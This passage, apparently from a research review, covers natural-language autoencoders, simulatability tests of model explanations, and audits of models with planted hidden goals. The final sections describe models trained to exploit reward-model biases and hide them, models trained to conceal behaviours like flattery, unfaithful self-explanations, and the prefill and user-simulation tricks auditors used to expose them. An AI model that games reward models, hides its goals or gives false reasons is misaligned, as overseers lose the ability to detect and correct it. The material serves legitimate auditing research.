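The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. With 64 chosen words, any loss in the language model's performance was too small to distinguish from zero. When a new verbaliser claimed that a word was in the text, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. Given one true and one false claim from the verbaliser, a probe ranked the true one higher 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaced true words in a description with false ones chosen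 to keep the reconstruction score high. The attacker removed about 87% of the score penalty for false words, which made the score nearly useless as a warning, but the probe still separated true words from false ones 95% of the time. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance.

The most reliable part of this repair is a probe, and it has the usual limits of probes. Somebody has to choose the content in advance, which is hard for a goal that nobody has thought of. The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set. The model also doesn't necessarily use the content that the probe can read. Dingeto found that patching the activation barely changed the model's behaviour, and he warns that a model could compute elsewhere. Training a model this way might produce an unused copy of the content that auditors asked to see.

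### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues instead changed the reward. They start from a blind spot in the squared error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four arrows, pointing right, left, up or down:

(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

A description that narrows the direction to "right or left" removes one of the two bits of uncertainty. But the reconstructor must answer with a single arrow of length 1. Because the average of right and left is zero, any answer has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. The score therefore doesn't reward the verbaliser for a true and informative statement.

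In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a blurred version of the activation and uses the text to help remove the blur. Suppose the blurred arrow could be pointing right or up. The description "right or left" rules out up, so it now earns a reward. Summed over many levels of blur, the reward in this example is about one bit, which is the correct value.

| Target model | Training | Classification accuracy | False or unsupported claims | Writing defects per description |
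|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The descriptions stayed nearly as useful and contained fewer false claims on all three models, though false claims still far outnumbered true ones. It isn't clear why a better measure of information should make text more truthful, and Lek and colleagues say that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording. The method comes closer to measuring the full mutual information between text and activation. This makes it a better version of the informational definition, but the objections to that definition still apply.

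### Testing on auditing tasks

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked what the descriptions are useful for. Anthropic already uses them when it examines Claude models before release, and has given them to auditing agents that search for planted goals. Using the small model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble this work but have known answers.

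Some of these tests require information that the model can't readily report, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. This is evidence that the descriptions are more than summaries, at least for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the essay alone, so the essay did contain enough information to infer the answer.

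Models trained to keep a secret word provide better evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models. Training the autoencoder on such differences improved the results, including on models it hadn't trained on. To use this method, an auditor needs the original model, and the secret has to be the main difference between the two models.

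Bazzani and Mossing also tried several changes to the method. Giving the verbaliser activations from many layers helped with information that is clearest in early layers, and adding a summary of earlier positions helped it estimate when old prose was written. To reduce false claims, they had a judge model reward true statements and penalise false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about Cornell, an ordinary verbaliser invented events at Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge throughout described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Adding the judge only for a short final phase worked better, making the claims substantially more accurate without much loss elsewhere.

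One of their tests comes close to a causal question. After thirty multiple-choice questions in which a mark points to the right option, the model answers one in which the same mark points to a wrong option. If it answers wrongly, the auditor has to decide from the description whether the mark misled it or whether it would have made the same mistake anyway. Bazzani and Mossing know the answer because they also ran the question without the misleading mark. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the recipe helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may hold little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, better reconstruction can't supply that information, and the auditor would do better to run the model again without the mark.

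Scores on every test improved early in training, but two of them then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. One of these tests involved identifying the period of a piece of old prose, and the other involved finding signs of the method the model had used on a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing think the verbaliser may drop such information in favour of details that are more useful for rebuilding the activation. Recovery of secret words, by contrast, kept improving for most of the run. There may be no single best point to stop training, and variance explained is a poor guide to when to stop, because it kept rising after some of the descriptions had become less useful to an auditor.

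## Studies of whether explanations help readers predict a model

Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps a reader predict a model's behavior. A reconstruction score instead compares a description with an activation, so it can be high even if a reader learns nothing about the model from the description. Simulatability tests apply to any kind of explanation, including a list of influential words, the output of an interpretability tool or a model's own account of its answer. Researchers first ran these tests on people, and recent studies often use language models as the readers.

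### Measuring what a reader gains

Forward simulation is a simpler version of the counterfactual test on altered inputs. A reader predicts the model's output for an input without having seen any output for a similar one. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both tests, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed in 2017.

Forward simulation is pointless if the explanation reveals the output. LIME, for example, approximates the model around one input by a weighted sum of features and reports a predicted probability along with the weights. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested readers on another. They also chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, since readers could otherwise do well by working out the right answer and ignoring the model. In the counterfactual test, half the alterations changed the output, so someone who always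 repeated the original output would be right only half the time.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects for leaks when the explanation and the test share an input. A second model tries to guess the output from the explanation alone, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The score then gives both groups equal weight:

adjusted gain = ½ × (average gain from leaking explanations + average gain from the others)

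Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise a reader's accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average gain is 35 points, but the adjusted gain is 15. A good explanation may well contain its conclusion, so the paper doesn't treat a leak as a fault in itself.

A reader who already predicts the model well has little to gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

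normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80% and a rise from 85% to 90% both give a third.

### What people like and what helps them

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw explanations from LIME, one of three other methods, or a combination of all four.

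Before seeing explanations, the students predicted about 63% of outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 points (95% interval ±8.8). Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6). These were the only clear gains in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual significance threshold. The intervals are wide, so the other methods may also have had some effect.

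The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a scale from 1 to 7. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain in accuracy. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. The study therefore found no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more useful, although it couldn't rule out a modest relationship.

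One of the failures involved a rule that gave a sufficient condition for a label but not a necessary one. The model labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and one method explained this with the rule that "bittersweet" is enough for a positive label. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the model labeled it negative. The rule did not help readers predict this because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet". Across all the explanations shown, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

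In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) raised a harder problem that affects both simulation tests and ratings. They simulated an AI that judged whether a plate of food was more than a certain percentage fat and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its decisions by either showing four similar plates or listing ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the plates, and most of them saw the AI's recommendations and explanations.

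People who predicted the AI's decisions were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the similar plates. Among people who made their own decisions with explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. Neither the prediction test nor people's preferences would have revealed this difference.

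Buçinca and colleagues think that people who have to predict an AI are forced to study its explanations, while people with a decision to make can skip them. An interview study with 11 people fits this account. They made their own decisions but had to think aloud, which made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as did the people in the prediction experiment. Auditors are paid to study explanations closely, so the prediction test may be a better guide to auditors than to ordinary users.

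An explanation can increase people's trust in a system even if it has no content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked 30 people to plan meals for a fictional mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". On a five-point scale, median trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Both the empty and the real explanations received a median rating of 4 for having the right scope and content.

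The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, compared with four people in each of the other groups. With ten people per group, a split at least this uneven between two groups would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The study is therefore only suggestive, but its advice is sound. Researchers should compare an explanation with an empty one as well as with none, because otherwise they can't tell whether its content had an effect.

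*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image-classification experiment in which people made the reverse error, underestimating a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Someone who chose explanations by how convincing they seemed might therefore reject a true account of a network that works in an unfamiliar way.

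### Language models that explain themselves

Early methods explained models with weights, rules and examples, but language models can write their own explanations. In 2023, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and had them explain their answers. They then prompted the same models to write up to ten altered questions for each explanation, and people used the explanation to infer how the model would answer them. These inferences matched the model's actual answers about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It made no clear difference whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering.

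Chen and colleagues checked that precision responds to the quality of an explanation by making a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But the correlation between precision and plausibility was only about 0.01 to 0.02. Different raters' judgments of plausibility correlated with each other at nearly 0.4, so disagreement between raters can't account for this result. However, each precision score rested on few altered questions, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation towards zero. The study gives good reason not to substitute plausibility for precision, though the two may still be weakly related.

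Precision doesn't subtract what a reader could have guessed without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations improved on such guesses, using five language models as readers. They did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most came from real records of patients, employees and bank customers, and the two records in a pair differed in at most two features. If a model predicts heart disease for one patient but not for another who differs only in age, a good explanation of the first answer should mention age.

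Explanations raised the readers' accuracy for every model by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

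About 5% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle could have justified the first choice, and only the second showed that GPT-5.2 didn't follow it.

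People may gain much less from such explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more right answers in 700. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points when the researchers altered the questions by adding relevant facts, but fell by 2 when GPT-3.5 wrote the altered questions.

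Some explanations made people change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For example, one participant read an explanation in which GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison was persuasive, but it didn't determine GPT-4's answer about police work.

In the same study, explanations helped language models far more than people, with an average gain of about 15 points for a strong model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this may be because the models, unlike the people, could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time. A large gain for a model is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help a person.

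### Finding odd behaviour and testing its causes

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different answers, and different explanations, when someone repeats the same prompt. A single changed answer may therefore be an accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August, reduce this problem by sampling many responses to each version of a prompt. Their method, CHIVE, has four steps:

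1. The target model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, which another model uses to count it from then on.
3. An agent edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
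4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues discard weakly supported cases.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number lies between 0 and 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses contained this kind of error. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 did.

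When another edit named the parameters "upper" and "lower", Gemma made the error 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script left the error rate at 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Gemma still got the range wrong 73% of the time when a comment explained what the parameters did. The resulting explanation is that names suggesting limits lead Gemma to misinterpret the function. This explanation covers only how the output depends on the prompt, not what Gemma's components do.

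Karvonen and colleagues base their labels only on the experiments, not on these explanations, because an agent may have missed another cause. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop claims in between. Leaving this gap makes the labels fairly reliable. A cut-off at exactly 30 would mislabel many claims, because the difference between two samples of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points when a behaviour occurs half of the time.

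The false claims are not obviously false, because each concerns an edit that the agent chose to try. Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims about vague causes, edits that change several things at once, and results that don't recur when an agent repeats the edit, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### No gain from three tools

A reader, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then saw the original conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

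The table gives the chance that a reader assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the reader had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
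| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any reader's score, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as a second target model, with all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, and with different numbers of tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also ran another model overnight to try to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted goals.

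The tools changed some of the readers' verdicts. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the claims whose edit mattered and 10% of the others, usually towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, so its overall accuracy changed little.

In one of the failures, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these descriptions, Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Without the descriptions, Opus had correctly traced the name to the default.

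The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search the autoencoder's descriptions for statements of the form "X causes Y". It found one for 3 of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour, or 0.6%. When the judge searched the descriptions of every word in the conversation, not only those Opus had selected, the figure rose to 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but they added almost nothing to what Opus could infer from the conversation.

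One would expect this if a description covers what an activation contains and the question is about what would happen under an edit. But the experiment doesn't show that activations lack the answer. They may contain it in a form that current tools miss, or it may be recoverable only from the weights or a circuit.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the prompt or activations. A reader who could edit the prompt would run the experiment that produced the label, and one who could swap or steer activations could approximate that experiment. The exclusion keeps the test fair, but it means that the null result applies only to tools that read activations and is not evidence against interventions.

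Defenders of these tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the defence when the tools are used to explain a behaviour someone has already noticed, although there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. The result is less relevant when the tools are used to search many conversations for behaviour nobody has noticed.

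### Training models to predict themselves

If reading activations doesn't help, a developer might train the model to give better explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for written reasoning that lets a reader predict its other answers. They add a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. Good reasoning mentions the hint's influence if and only if removing the hint would change the answer. If the reasoning misleads the reader, the model rewrites it, and the rewritten version becomes a training example.

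For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this raised the reader's score by about 35 points with planted hints, but by about 2 points with more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the first combines the rates of correct detections and correct dismissals while the second is plain accuracy. Still, the gap suggests that the model improved much more at reporting hints than at explaining itself. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer.

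Karvonen and colleagues used their more varied claims to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on roughly 37,000 and 40,000 questions respectively. Each question came after one of the model's own responses, and the model had to say whether a given edit would change its behaviour. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score from reading the same conversations, including conversations from a source not used in training.

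The training also helped with planted hints, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the answer did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model improved at ranking the cases but still predicted a change in only 11% of those where one occurred.

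Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. When asked why it had agreed with a user, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had affected its answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't. On the conversations from CHIVE, both models' trained explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped, but they asked about simple records with a few features, while the CHIVE questions were about mistakes and odd behaviour in long conversations.

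A model might predict itself by drawing on internal information that outsiders can't see, or by learning the same patterns an outsider could learn. To test which, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on equal data about themselves and about each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had found that models explained themselves better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may need more data to appear on their broader task. If a model has no such advantage, its report about itself is no more informative than a well-trained outsider's prediction.

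Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe, which makes the labels out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested how much this matters by controlling the share of labels that matched Qwen3-8B's current behaviour. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations described its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, they no longer matched either behaviour. Some outdated labels are therefore tolerable, at least for the planted hints used in the experiment.

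### What a correct prediction leaves open

The main advantage of simulatability is that researchers can check it without knowing how the model works internally. They need only the model's answers, so they can use the same questions to compare a circuit diagram, a feature list and a paragraph of English. They can also find errors that a careful reader would miss, such as GPT-5.2's principle about active measures.

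But a false explanation can pass a prediction test if the test inputs don't distinguish it from the true one. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. Anyone who believed this reason would have predicted all 30 choices correctly. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A test that changed the wording of the request but kept the order of the list might not have revealed that the stated reason was false.

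If an explanation wrongly attributes the output to the idle copy, no edit to the prompt can reveal the error, because the copy matches the output on every input. The error matters less to someone who wants to predict the model's behavior than to someone who plans to change the model by removing a component.

An accurate explanation of a model's mechanism can also score zero if the reader can already predict the model from the conversation. The three tools' failure to help Opus therefore doesn't show that their outputs were false. A weaker reader might have gained from the same outputs, as the weaker judge did in Hong and Roth's study.

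Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the target model can try the edited prompt and doesn't need a prediction. They defend the test as practice for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. A tool that fails on the checkable questions deserves less trust on the others. Success would be harder to interpret, because the checkable questions all have causes that an agent could find by editing a prompt. As with the dormant trigger, testing an explanation of a hidden goal would require inputs on which the goal changes the model's behaviour.

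## Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model, which lets them check that it affects behaviour on at least some inputs. They then give the model to human or AI auditors who don't know the goal and count how often the auditors find it. To score such an audit, researchers have to decide what counts as a goal, as opposed to a set of habits or knowledge that the model never acts on.

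### Habits, knowledge and goals

Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the better explanation, because a dog trying to change its owner's mind would give up or try something else.

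The same test applies to models. An agent with a goal pursues the same end by different means when circumstances change. Suppose a model adds chocolate to every recipe. Two accounts of this are

habit: added ingredient = chocolate
goal: added ingredient = whatever the model believes will earn a high score

Both accounts predict the same recipes as long as the model believes that chocolate earns high scores. Only the second predicts that the recipes will change if the model learns that the scorers now prefer nuts.

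Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief or desire to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. If we know any two of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often guess the third. We can usually take an animal's desires for granted and infer its beliefs from its actions, but we are unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, so a single action fits many combinations. A model that switches to nuts might want a high score, or it might have read the remark about nuts as an instruction. The test therefore needs a control, such as attributing the same preference to someone who isn't scoring the model.

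Counterfactual simulatability comes closest to this test, while mutual information doesn't test for a goal at all. Simulatability measures whether the explanation "it wants high scores" lets a reader predict what the model does in altered circumstances, but the alteration has to change which action serves the goal. If researchers only reword the request for a recipe, a reader who attributes the behaviour to habit can predict it just as well. Researchers can run the same test inside the network by replacing the model's belief about what earns a high score and checking whether the recipe changes to match. Removing a component and seeing the chocolate disappear is weaker evidence, because habits depend on components too. The evidence would be stronger if removing that component also stopped the model's other odd behaviours.

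The definitions work especially poorly for two kinds of model. The first contains information about a goal it doesn't pursue, perhaps because its training data described models that did. The second has a dormant goal, which has no effect until a trigger appears.

| Definition | Goal known but not pursued | Dormant goal, no trigger among the test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | A probe may be able to read the goal, but the output doesn't vary with it. | The same |
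| Sufficiency | Keeping the component while the rest varies produces no misbehaviour. | The same |
| Necessity | Removing the component prevents no misbehaviour. | The same |
| Interventional effect | Amplifying the component may produce misbehaviour that would never occur in use. | Amplifying it may produce the misbehaviour that the trigger would cause. |
| Counterfactual simulatability | "It doesn't pursue the goal" predicts every answer and is true. | "It doesn't pursue the goal" predicts every answer and is false. |

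Only the second model is dangerous, but an auditor could get the same results from both and would need an input containing the trigger to tell them apart.

A goal also doesn't have to correspond to any one component. Smith and colleagues give the analogy of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may simply search through possible moves. In that case no component represents a discovered attack, and inspecting the components one by one would not reveal the pattern.

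### The reward-bias model

The best-known planted goal comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research review, the model first trained on synthetic documents about 52 made-up biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then learned from chat transcripts to exploit 47 of these biases. It also learned to conceal what it was doing.

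Some of the biases were harmful. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the documents described a fictional University of Oxford paper, which reported among other things that reward models give lower scores to advice to see a doctor.

The model also exploited the remaining five biases, which it knew only from the documents. This would be expected if it had a goal of pleasing reward models, but not if it had only learned 47 separate habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and found that the result depended on the training method. When the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it exploited both the practised and the held-out biases more often. When it only imitated high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more often but the held-out ones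 less often. This drop may come from errors in filtering the training data. Still, an auditor who tested only the practised biases could have concluded that both versions had the goal.

Another test used the kind of control described above. The model read several news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as one for bullet points, and then answered a question about another article. In some cases the preference belonged to reward models, and in others to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. For the original Haiku model, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training, so it responded specifically to what reward models like. For the Llama version, the difference grew only slightly and could be noise. The evidence of a goal is therefore better for the original model than for the Llama version, but 11 points is a modest effect, and habits may also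 play a part.

### Four teams and their tools

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing what was wrong with it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model ordinary messages and did not find it.

Two of the three successful teams had sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. The third had none, but it could write the beginning of the model's answer. It started a supposedly hidden scratchpad with a sentence about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the goal.

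Another method makes the model write the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the model had been trained to keep secrets in its role as assistant, and that the simulated user would sometimes reveal everything. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that this happened in only 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the original model continued a third-person description of its own odd behaviour. Neither method worked on their Llama version after it had learned to resist questioning.

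Only four teams took part, and all three that succeeded had access to the training data, so the audit can't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed. Later work suggests that they may have served partly as a way to search that data. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%, because single agents tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper.

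### The same model without its training data

An auditor can't count on finding training documents that reveal a model's goal, because such documents may be very rare, or the goal may emerge without any particular data being responsible. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore audited the reward-bias model again, using a natural-language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder that they had trained only on generic text. They ran the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the original audit.

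In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the natural-language autoencoder but no training data found the root cause between 12% and 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found the chocolate described as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help in any version of the audit.

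Agents that could search all the training data also did better with the natural-language autoencoder. But agents that could search only the first-phase data, which contained the fictional paper, did better still. They often searched for "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately, so the autoencoder was close to a distraction. Agents with all the data mostly searched the later phases, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from those phases.

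The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work at Anthropic had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used that depth for their general tests of the method, so an auditor without the earlier work might well have picked the wrong layer. Although the agents didn't need the training data, they benefited from earlier research on this model.

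The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours, or quirks, that agents found. It mostly helped them connect a quirk they had already seen to the idea of reward-model bias.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an audit as a win if the report established that the model knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, which is an informational standard. They could treat this knowledge as part of the root cause because they knew that training had taught the model to act on it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model couldn't assume this, because the tool might produce similar descriptions for a model that had only read the documents. Running the tool on a copy of the model saved after the first phase of training would show whether the descriptions distinguish a goal from knowledge alone.

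The descriptions may also draw on the verbaliser's own memory, because it starts as a copy of the audited model, which already has some knowledge of the Oxford paper. A mention of the paper may therefore not come from the activation. The activation still seems to play some part, because the verbalisers for the later layer had the same knowledge and didn't mention reward models. The tool can be useful despite this limitation, since an auditor of a real model would also start from a copy.

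Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had more success with an ordinary sparse autoencoder on their Llama version, although they didn't run an audit with it. One feature was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford paper. One would expect such different behaviours to share a feature if a single goal lay behind them. But in the original Llama the feature responds to chemistry and technology as well as machine learning, so its label alone might not have helped an auditor. A causal test would switch the feature off and check whether all of these behaviours became rarer together.

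### Fifty-six models

A result for one model may depend on how that model acquired its goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied this in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Not all of these are goals in the sense above, since constant flattery could easily be a habit.

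Some models learned a planted behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed it. Each model was then trained to hide its behaviour, either by imitating answers that didn't reveal it or by a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that admit to it. There were 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training models to hide them.

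The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with many prompts at once | 58.0% |
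| Letting it write the user's messages, with many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Starting its answers for it, with many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

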